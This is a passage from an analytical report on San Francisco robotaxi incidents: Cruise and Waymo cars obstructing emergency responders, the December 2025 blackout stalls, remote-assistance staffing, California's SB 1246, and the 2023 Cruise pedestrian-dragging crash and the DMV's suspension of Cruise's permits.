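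According to the second report, the Cruise cars were still there when the crew loaded the patient. Police had tried and failed to take manual control of them, so the crew had to find an officer to move a police car out of the way. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital. The crew wrote that the delay, "no matter how minimal", had contributed to a poor outcome.

Cruise denied this in a statement quoted in KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts*. The company said the first car left when the light turned green and the other stopped to yield to responders. It also said that traffic kept flowing to the right of the stopped car, and that the ambulance had a clear path and left as soon as the patient was aboard.

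Cruise showed its footage to reporters. *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (The New York Times, 2023) reports that the footage appeared to show one car leaving before the crew loaded the patient and the other staying until after the patient's ambulance had left. Other vehicles, including a second ambulance, passed the stopped car on its right. The patient's ambulance passed it about 90 seconds after loading.

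The footage contradicts the crew's account of two cars blocking the way during loading, and it limits how long the remaining car could have held up the ambulance after that. The crew may have needed some of the 90 seconds anyway to secure the patient and get ready to drive. Nobody had measured the delay when the crew first wrote that it had contributed to the outcome. Two days after the incident, a supervisor noted that the department was still trying to find out how long the ambulance had waited.

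Given the patient's condition, there is no good evidence that the Cruise cars changed the outcome. According to SFist's *Pedestrian Who Died in August Incident the SFFD Blamed on Cruise Vehicles* (2023), press reports said the fire chief had blamed Cruise for the death, but city agencies later called those reports "inaccurate". But Cruise went too far in claiming that its car never impeded the ambulance. The video shows an open lane, but it doesn't show that the crew could safely rely on it, since the empty car beside it might have moved at any moment. By Cruise's own account, its staff moved the car only after the ambulance had left.

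### The record since Cruise left

Incidents fell after Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023. The Verge Today's *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* cites fire department data given to the San Francisco Chronicle and attributes most of the drop to Cruise's absence. That fits the earlier file, in which Cruise accounted for about two-thirds of the incidents.

In July 2026, Mariano Elias of the fire department said the department had 31 internal documents on robotaxi incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The article doesn't give the period they cover. Elias described fire engines meeting a Waymo nose to nose. The car recognizes the siren but stops where it is, much as cars did in 2023. Crews can scan a code on the car to report that it is in the way, but he said this works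 only some of the time.

The longest delays on record come from the blackout of December 20, 2025, when many Waymos stalled at once. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported after a hearing in March 2026 that at least three of them had directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In at least one case, responders spent 53 minutes on hold for a Waymo representative, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

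Waymo apologized for the disruption but declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. In 2023, the city had complained that Cruise would not disclose the same information.

### From reports to rates

The number of reports depends on how often crews file them. In late April 2023, a senior fire officer noted that many incidents were going unreported and told battalion chiefs to make sure crews filed reports, so some of the increase that spring probably reflects better reporting. The file also has no report on the August 17 collision, the most serious crash of the period between a robotaxi and a fire department vehicle.

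The incident count also needs to be compared with the number of emergency calls. The fire department answered 30,136 calls in May and June 2026, 2,553 more than in the same months of 2023, according to the San Francisco Fire Commission's minutes, *Fire Commission Regular Meeting* (2026). The file has 22 incidents from May and June 2023, or about one for every 1,250 calls. If the 31 documents from 2026 cover three months or more, the current rate per call is lower, even though Waymo alone now has more than 1,200 cars in the city. That would be a real improvement, but the department would have to publish the documents' dates to confirm it.

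Cruise counted more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in San Francisco in the first seven months of 2023. The fire department's file has just under 30 Cruise incidents from those months, or about one per 6,000 interactions. That rate makes Cruise's record look better than it was, because the company didn't define an interaction and might have counted ambulances passing on the other side of the street.

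Nobody seems to have a comparable count for human drivers, who also get in the way. The garbage truck that held up Engine 12 had a human driver, and in March 2023 an officer who found two Cruise cars blocking Geary Street complained about double-parked cars there too. Without that count, the reports can't show whether a robotaxi is more likely than an ordinary car to obstruct a fire engine. But they give some reason to think that an empty car is harder to clear once it has stopped, because there is no driver a firefighter can tell to move.

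The DMV's new immobilization reports will cover only some incidents like those in the 2023 file, because most of those cars eventually left by themselves or with remote help, and the reports generally exclude such stops. They would probably omit the Waymo that kept Engine 2 in its station for over two minutes.

### Why crash records don't answer the question

Robotaxi companies usually answer criticism of their cars with crash statistics. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team of Waymo researchers, compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. This is strong evidence that the cars seldom hurt people by hitting them, but it doesn't measure harm to a patient several blocks away whose ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi.

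Federal crash reports also leave out harm from delays. NHTSA has a report of a minor collision in December 2025 involving a Waymo that had stopped at a red light as a fire engine crossed the intersection. In May 2026, it received another about a Waymo that had stopped to let an ambulance pass, though the ambulance wasn't on an emergency run. Neither caused a reported injury. The 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout could have done far more harm, but crash databases don't cover delays without a collision.

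Obstruction reports are also a poor measure of crash safety. A car that stops whenever it detects a siren may avoid hitting a fire engine but still block its way, so a software change could improve either the crash record or the obstruction record while worsening the other. The reports also give equal weight to a 30-second wait at a false alarm and a half-hour obstruction at a working fire. To compare the harm from delays with the injuries that safer driving prevents, the city would need to know how long each delay lasted and what happened to the patient or the building.

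## When many vehicles stall at once

Most of the fire department's reports concern one or two cars, which a crew can usually drive around or have a technician retrieve. During a blackout on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer in one part of San Francisco, and dispatchers who called the company waited on hold.

### Why a fleet fails together

In a correlated failure, many vehicles fail in the same way, at the same time and for the same reason. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) applied the term to an incident on March 31, 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped on Wuhan's roads, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported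 that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

Cars with the same software tend to react to the same situation in the same way. If one hesitates at a dark traffic light, the rest probably will too. A shared map that leaves out a road closure can send one car after another into a dead end. When a cellular network or a company server fails, every car that depends on it loses contact with the remote staff.

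The cars also share remote assistants. A company hires enough assistants for an ordinary day, so a surge in requests can leave cars waiting even when the cars and the network are working.

Stopped robotaxis can also block each other, as Smith noticed of some Waymos in pictures of the blackout (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). To clear such a jam, staff may have to free one particular car first, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car's request separately.

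### Cruise's clusters in 2022 and 2023

On the evening of May 18, 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents seen by WIRED (*Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco*, 2022). Staff couldn't see where the cars were, talk to passengers or use the tool for steering stopped cars to the roadside. Cruise said the cars had been able to pull over by themselves.

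On June 28, nearly 60 Cruise cars stalled over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server. As many as 20 of them jammed a downtown street. According to a Reddit post cited by The Drive, the first of six or seven employees arrived after about 20 minutes, and they eventually drove the cars away. A handful of people could clear that street because the cars were lined up together. They would have needed much longer if the 20 cars had been at separate intersections. In September, the CPUC said it was examining more stalls, The Washington Times (2022) reported.

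About ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach neighborhood on August 11, 2023. A Cruise manager told city supervisor Aaron Peskin that a music festival, about four miles away, had affected cellular service and the remote advisors' ability to route cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*.

KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reported that Cruise later changed its account. The company now said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car and others had queued behind it. But it also said that limited bandwidth had slowed its advisors' guidance to several cars, and that the jam took about 15 minutes to clear. Peskin replied that, whatever had stopped the cars, the staff couldn't reach them in time to move them. He was right that the new explanation didn't excuse the network problem, since one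 blocked car is routine if an advisor can help it promptly.

### The blackout of December 20, 2025

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the answer.

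This worked for several hours, according to Waymo's (2026) filing with the CPUC. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion.

City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) show that firefighters had trouble well before 5 p.m. The table combines the two accounts.

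| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights are already out |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation surge |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo will delay it by 40 minutes |
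| 5:32 | The city warns robotaxi companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about that car |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the return of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports of robotaxi incidents to the city reach their peak |

Waymo announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025), and resumed most service the next day.

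The suspension prevented new trips, but it didn't free cars already waiting at intersections. Waymo also had to park its remaining cars or bring them back through the same dark streets. That probably helps explain why reports peaked after 5:55, though some people may have reported incidents late.

Waymo could have acted sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, its staff explained the delay by saying that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic and that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The second reason is weak, because Waymo could have refused new bookings and still finished the trips in progress. Mayor Lurie said he had called the company and asked it to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

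Waymo's emergency hotline, the responders' backup for getting a stranded car moved, also failed. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests was to blame for the slow hotline as well.

The city had an earlier, smaller warning on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

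### What the numbers leave out

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the 1,593 stops average about two per car. SFCTA mistakenly described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After over 96% of the stops, the cars resumed driving autonomously. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

The city counted 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. The true number was probably higher, because transit staff prioritized running the service over writing reports.

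The figure of 1,593 is a poor measure of the disruption. Waymo points out that it includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic or another driver's erratic behavior. But it also excludes every stop shorter than two minutes, and a car stopped at a dark intersection for 90 seconds can hold up many people. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objected to that cutoff and listed what Waymo had not disclosed, including the number of requests, how long the answers took and how long the cars stood still. Without the stop durations, the 96% figure is not very reassuring, because it counts a car that drove on after 40 minutes the same as one that drove on after two.

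Waymo at first refused to give the CPUC even the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figure three weeks later. Where and for how long a car blocks a public street is hardly a secret, since anyone standing there can see it, and the city needs both facts to plan for the next emergency.

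### How a small team falls behind

An invented example shows how quickly a remote team can become overloaded. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 15 assistants, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. On an ordinary day, each car needs help once an hour:

- One assistant can handle 3,600 ÷ 30 = 120 requests an hour.
- The team can handle 15 × 120 = 1,800 requests an hour.
- The cars send 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 requests an hour.
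- The assistants are busy 1,000 ÷ 1,800 = 56% of the time.

Now suppose that a blackout makes each car need help after every 5 minutes of driving. If help always came at once and took half a minute, each car would send a request every 5.5 minutes. The fleet of 1,000 cars would then send about 10,900 requests an hour (1,000 × 60 ÷ 5.5), six times what the team can handle.

The assistants still clear only 1,800 an hour, so the cars have to wait their turn:

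- The team needs 1,000 ÷ 1,800 = 0.556 hours, or about 33 minutes, to help every car once.
- Each car's cycle therefore lasts about 33 minutes.
- The car drives for 5 of those minutes and gets help for half a minute.
- It waits for the remaining 28 minutes or so.

At any moment, about 150 cars are driving, 15 are getting help and 835 are standing still. The company would need at least 91 assistants to prevent a lasting backlog, though they would look fairly idle on an ordinary day. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that waiting cars never create more requests by blocking other cars.

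The example has 67 cars for each assistant. Waymo had about 43 for each agent on duty in February 2026. Its fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would now have about 64 cars, but it may well have added staff.

A shortage of staff may not fully explain the December stalls. Seventy agents, each taking 30 seconds per request, could clear 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals that entire day. Even if every crossing had produced a request, a fully available team could have answered them all in under an hour. Either requests took much longer than 30 seconds, cars sent far more requests than they made crossings, or many agents were busy elsewhere or couldn't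 connect.

Before Waymo published its account, Smith speculated that wireless links might have failed, the cars might have rejected the advice they got, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo blamed only the backlog. Waymo's request and response times would show which explanation is right.

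### Waymo's fixes and the state's questions

Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they worked in smaller outages. It now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the city hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also trained its hotline staff further and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

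These changes address the cause Waymo identified. But at the hearing, the company declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have more capacity. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, called the stalls an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That seems fair, since most of the cars could drive and many were waiting for a person.

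A California regulator was looking into the stalls within three days, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). In January, a CPUC judge asked how many cars had stopped, for how long and why, and how they affected emergency services. The CPUC's *Email Ruling* (2026) gave companies and other parties until January 30 to respond and until February 13 to reply to each other.

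San Francisco asked the CPUC to work with the DMV to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and to make companies test those plans in exercises with city agencies. Waymo answered that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC's rulemaking to address. The city had the better argument, because Waymo's fixes are voluntary and deal mainly with dark traffic lights, and other companies with the same weakness don't have to adopt them.

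### What SB 1246 requires in a fleetwide emergency

From July 2028, SB 1246 will require companies to tell cities about large failures. The final text covers events arising from shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system. An event qualifies if it immobilizes "a substantial number" of a company's vehicles in one local jurisdiction or leaves them unable to drive safely or do their job, or if it is likely to do either.

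If such a failure may create a traffic hazard or impede an emergency response, the company must immediately report the location and status of the cars to the affected local governments, including their emergency dispatchers. It must also send technicians, where appropriate, to cars that remote staff can't recover.

This definition is narrower than the June version. Analysts for the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance had criticized that version because it could overload officials with notices about minor incidents. They suggested revising the number, proportion or density of vehicles that would count, but the final text does not specify how many cars are "substantial". Twenty stalled cars could block traffic across a small town but have little effect in San Francisco. The DMV could clarify the term by publishing examples.

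A blackout like the one in December is better read as meeting the definition, since the cars would be waiting for the same overloaded staff. A company might argue that it doesn't, because the power failure began outside its systems. It is harder to say whether a flood that strands several cars separately would qualify.

Even a justified notice can add to dispatchers' work. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's 911 operators took 3,978 calls, over 40% more than average. A phone call listing hundreds of cars would be useless to them. A live map would be much better, but the law doesn't specify a format.

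Under SB 1246's rule on communications capacity, each company uses its own design, hazard analysis and capacity planning to work out the maximum number of remote sessions it must support at once. It must also have enough staff on duty to respond "immediately" to every request for remote help. The staffing duty does not apply when a wider telecommunications failure, outside the company's direct control, has compromised a car's cellular connection.

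Taken literally, the staffing duty is very demanding. The invented company would need at least 91 assistants available during the blackout, and more to avoid short waits. Neither of the law's civil penalties covers this duty, though the smaller one applies to a failure to notify cities. On staffing, the DMV has leverage mainly over companies that want to expand.

The exception for network failures is reasonable, because extra staff can't help a car they can't reach. But an earthquake could easily trigger the exception, and SB 1246 does not specify what a car should do on its own in that case.

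The law will also require companies to acknowledge an emergency geofencing message within two minutes, so a dispatcher will at least know that it arrived. The lack of such an acknowledgment may have contributed to the Grant Avenue incident.

### Comparing the remedies

The invented fleet gives a rough idea of how much each change would help while the blackout lasts.

| Change to the invented fleet | Average wait for help |
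|---|---|
| No change | 28 minutes |
| 30 assistants instead of 15 | 11 minutes |
| 500 cars instead of 1,000 | 11 minutes |
| Each car needs help after 15 minutes of driving instead of 5 | 18 minutes |
| Each request takes 10 seconds instead of 30 | 6 minutes |
| 30 assistants, and help needed after 15 minutes of driving | 1 minute |

Adding staff is the most flexible remedy, because a person can deal with a flood or a parade as well as a dark traffic light, but extra staff can't help if the network is down. Keeping dozens of people on standby for a rare disaster is also expensive. A company could train office employees as a reserve, but it would have to do this in advance, because California requires it to test and certify assistants for each type of request.

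Reducing requests costs less and helps every car at once, which is presumably why Waymo started there. But a car may then go ahead when a person would have told it to wait. The Taxi Workers Alliance cited social media reports of Waymos driving through dark intersections without stopping during the blackout. These reports are weak evidence, but Waymo should check for such mistakes before it lets cars cross without asking. A fix for one cause of stalls may also not prevent stalls from another. In November 2026, flooded streets stopped several Waymos in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

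Better default behavior is the only one of these remedies that still works when staff and networks both fail. For example, a car that gets no answer within a minute could leave the intersection and find a place to park. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a system that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4. Regulators should at least require companies to demonstrate what their cars do when nobody answers.

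Cars that can't move by themselves need on-site crews, but those crews are slow. If each of December's 63 retrievals had taken 30 minutes, ten technicians would have needed more than three hours, and they would have had to drive through the same gridlock. Crews should go first to cars that block fire stations, hospitals and transit lines.

When a company has warning, as it might for a storm but not an earthquake, it can temporarily shrink its fleet so that there are fewer cars to rescue. Waymo did this before the November storm and then paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars still got stuck, one blocking a flooded intersection, but the disruption was much smaller than in December.

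The Taxi Workers Alliance wants a lasting limit on the number of robotaxis, which would also protect its members from competition. Koopman and Missy Cummings of George Mason University took a more moderate position in a Reuters article on LexisNexis (2025), proposing extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size to ensure that the company can handle a large-scale failure. The DMV, which can already restrict fleet size, could tie growth to a successful drill. That would be fairer than a fixed cap, because 2,000 cars that can clear an intersection without help pose less risk than 500 that can't.

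## The 2023 suspension of Cruise's driverless permits

After the fire engine collision in August 2023, Cruise agreed to cut its fleet to no more than 50 driverless cars in San Francisco by day and 150 by night. The cut was meant to last until the DMV finished investigating and the company took "appropriate corrective actions", according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. The DMV had only requested the cut, but it warned that it could suspend or revoke Cruise's permits if there was a risk to public safety, Mission Local reported.

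Shrinking a fleet reduces how often its cars encounter fire engines and pedestrians, but it doesn't change how each car drives. On the night of October 2, one of Cruise's remaining cars ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

### The crash at Fifth and Market

The most detailed account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC, together with a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines scattered through the two documents.

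At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove toward the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, where a woman had started to cross against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
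|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 before | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
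| 1.78 after | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 after | The car starts moving again, with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good | 0 |

The Cruise car's sensors had tracked the woman for about 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. The software had predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up while she was still in its lane. The paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way.

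After the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently. It last recognized her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked because the software detected something in the road ahead.

To determine what kind of collision had happened, the software then used the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The woman was so low and close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only her raised leg was in view, bent toward the next lane. The software wrongly concluded that the impact was on the side of the car.

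Because of that error, the car began the response Cruise used for less severe collisions, pulling over to stop in the outermost lane, instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but Cruise's map had the lane's edge mislabeled, so the software searched for another place to stop. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the collision.

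The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it set off. As it dragged the woman, one of its wheels slipped. The software detected the difference in wheel speed, treated it as a fault in the car and brought the car to a stop. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs the whole time.

Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or other hardware, and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car was working as Cruise had built it, so the other cars in the fleet would probably have done the same thing in the same position.

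### What the car should have done

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have stopped in time if the software had ordered full braking 0.78 seconds before contact. At that point she was just landing in the car's lane, about two seconds after the Nissan hit her.

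Koopman argues that the Cruise car had time to avoid the pedestrian. Seeing her stuck in traffic one lane away was already a warning sign, and seeing another car hit her should have been a stronger one. He also notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the Cruise car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane.

A human driver might well have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so a driver could have stopped in time only by watching the Nissan, reacting at the fast end of that range, and braking hard.

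Cruise's robotaxi compares much worse with a human driver after the collision than before it. Exponent accepts that an attentive person would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman thinks a robotaxi should not move after a collision until it knows the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it. If it has just hit a person or lost track of one, he thinks it should wait for a remote assistant to confirm that it can move.

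Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. According to notes of a later interview, one of them had seen the woman thrown onto the hood and could hear the bumps. If the car had waited even ten seconds, that person would have had a chance to keep it still, and the wait would barely have delayed other traffic.

Waiting for remote staff helps only if they handle the situation properly, which Cruise's staff did not do that night. Based on information from the remote center, Cruise first classified the crash as a minor collision. Koopman found no indication that anyone working for Cruise called 911, although a bystander called within about two minutes. When emergency crews arrived, they had to tell the remote staff over the car's voice link to keep the car where it was.

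Koopman suggests that criticism of stalled robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly. He has no direct evidence, but Cruise did have an incentive to do so, because by October 2023 firefighters and city officials had been complaining for more than a year about its cars stopping in the street and staying there. A company can address such complaints without having its cars move after a crash if its software distinguishes between reasons for stopping. A car with a failing sensor should normally try to get out of the lane, while a car that has just hit something should stay put until someone has checked the scene.

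Koopman's later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that Cruise could have kept a safety driver in the car while it was still developing the technology. That would almost certainly have prevented the dragging, but Cruise would have had to give up its driverless service.

### What Cruise told officials

Cruise's managers learned about the dragging early the next morning. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer wrote in the company's emergency chat channel that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees attended a 6:00 meeting where staff discussed the dragging. At 6:28, someone posted a link in the channel to a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras that showed the whole event, including the dragging.

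Cruise then briefed one agency after another. Its plan was to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

| Who Cruise briefed on October 3 | What they saw | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No request for more information |
| NHTSA | Interrupted video; the presenter stopped it after the impact and did not resume | The same afternoon |
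| DMV and Highway Patrol | Disputed | October 13 |
| CPUC | No video, by phone; Cruise says it offered one, and the CPUC analyst says it did not | October 19 |
| City transportation, police and fire departments | Full video, several times, without problems | Not stated |

Only the city officials in the last row discussed the dragging with Cruise. They noticed that the car had started moving again, asked whether the woman was underneath it, and got a truthful answer. In the other briefings, nobody from Cruise brought it up.

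According to the DMV, the footage it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the full video, though one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks that the evidence favors Cruise's account, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the end clearly.

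Cruise's staff knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian but didn't tell the DMV, which needed to know. That omission matters more than the dispute over the video. The staff also knew that the dragging was important. In notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA's briefing, a company lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". Two people told Quinn Emanuel that, after the DMV meeting, an employee had expressed relief that officials hadn't noticed the dragging.

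Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA were also incomplete. The agency requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports, which a paralegal had prepared. It included the dragging in the 30-day report only after General Motors urged it to. Well into the afternoon of October 3, the company was telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman, though senior communications staff knew by then that this was untrue.

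Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found no proof that anyone set out to mislead them. Its best evidence is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to the city the same day. That counts against an organized cover-up, but it doesn't excuse employees who realized that the DMV had missed the dragging and decided not to mention it.

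The report also has limits as evidence. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman recommends reading both the legal and technical documents as the version of events most favorable to Cruise.

### The DMV's order and its legal grounds

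The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and asked Cruise for complete footage on October 10. Three days later, Cruise showed the DMV a different recording. After officials objected, the company uploaded the 45-second video. At a meeting on October 16, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading the department, and a Highway Patrol official told the company that it had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such information.

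On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It issued a separate order for each permit and gave two legal grounds in each order.

| Permit | Legal ground | The DMV's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The vehicles are not safe for public operation | The car moved with a pedestrian underneath, and other Cruise cars may also respond unsafely |
| Deployment | The company misrepresented safety information | Cruise did not disclose the pullover on October 3 |
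| Driverless testing | Public safety requires an immediate suspension | Cruise's test cars may have the same weakness |
| Driverless testing | An act or omission by the company makes testing an unreasonable risk | The omission kept the DMV from evaluating the cars properly and promptly |

The safety ground in the first *Order of Suspension* (2023), under section 228.20(b)(6) of the rules then in force, rests on a single crash. The DMV concluded only that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. One crash is stronger evidence against Cruise's fleet than it would be against a taxi company with a thousand human drivers, because all of Cruise's cars shared the software that had failed.

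The misrepresentation ground, section 228.20(b)(3), is easier to challenge. The DMV complained that Cruise had failed to disclose something, and a company could argue that silence isn't misrepresentation. If the DMV was right that the video ended at the first stop, Cruise gave it a false picture of the crash, which fits the term well. The ground is weaker if Cruise played the full video over a bad connection. The suspension could have stood on the safety ground alone, which doesn't depend on that dispute.

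The second *Order of Suspension* (2023) avoids this problem because the testing rules covered any "act or omission" that created an unreasonable risk. The DMV acknowledged that the car in the crash was operating under the deployment permit, but it suspended the testing permit too because it had no reason to think the test cars would behave differently. If it had suspended only the deployment permit, Cruise could have kept testing empty driverless cars, with the same risk to pedestrians.

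### How the stop worked

The deployment order required Cruise to "cease all commercial operations of autonomous vehicles on public roads", and the testing order did the same for driverless test vehicles. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under a suspended permit. Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the deployment permit and 60 days to request one on the testing permit. The DMV would have to hold the deployment hearing within 21 days. Requesting a hearing would not pause either suspension.

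The orders did not suspend Cruise's third permit, so it could still test its cars in California with a safety driver. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the suspension had no set end date. To get its permits back, Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the problems. The department asked what caused the crash, what Cruise had changed, how it had tested the changes, and why it had not shared complete data at the start.

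The DMV could not stop the cars itself, so it relied on Cruise to bring its fleet in. It emailed the order to the company at 10:28 a.m., as it announced the suspension publicly. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that Cruise would stop driverless operations in the city.

No public record seems to show when Cruise's last driverless car left the road. The suspension took effect immediately, but the orders didn't explain what to do with cars already carrying passengers, or require Cruise to report when its fleet was off the street. A sensible company would finish or safely cut short the trips in progress and then send the cars to a depot, which could take an hour or more. The DMV should have asked for a final count and the time the last car left the road, because without them it couldn't easily tell whether the shutdown was prompt.

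On October 23, a political consultant warned Cruise that the DMV was considering action. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its head of government affairs spoke to the DMV's director the next morning and asked for more time. The director said he would consider it, but the DMV issued the order anyway.

The suspension did not apply in Arizona and Texas, where Cruise also carried passengers. In its first message to officials in Washington after the order, Cruise described a pause in San Francisco and gave an update on its service in those two states. On October 27, Cruise told NHTSA that it had decided to pause driverless operations everywhere to rebuild public trust.

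For up to three days, cars that California considered unsafe could still carry passengers in other states. Cruise stopped them voluntarily, under heavy public and political pressure but without an order from Arizona, Texas or the federal government. If it had refused, stopping the cars would have required each state to act under its own law, or NHTSA to use its powers over safety defects.

### The recall, the penalties and the end of Cruise

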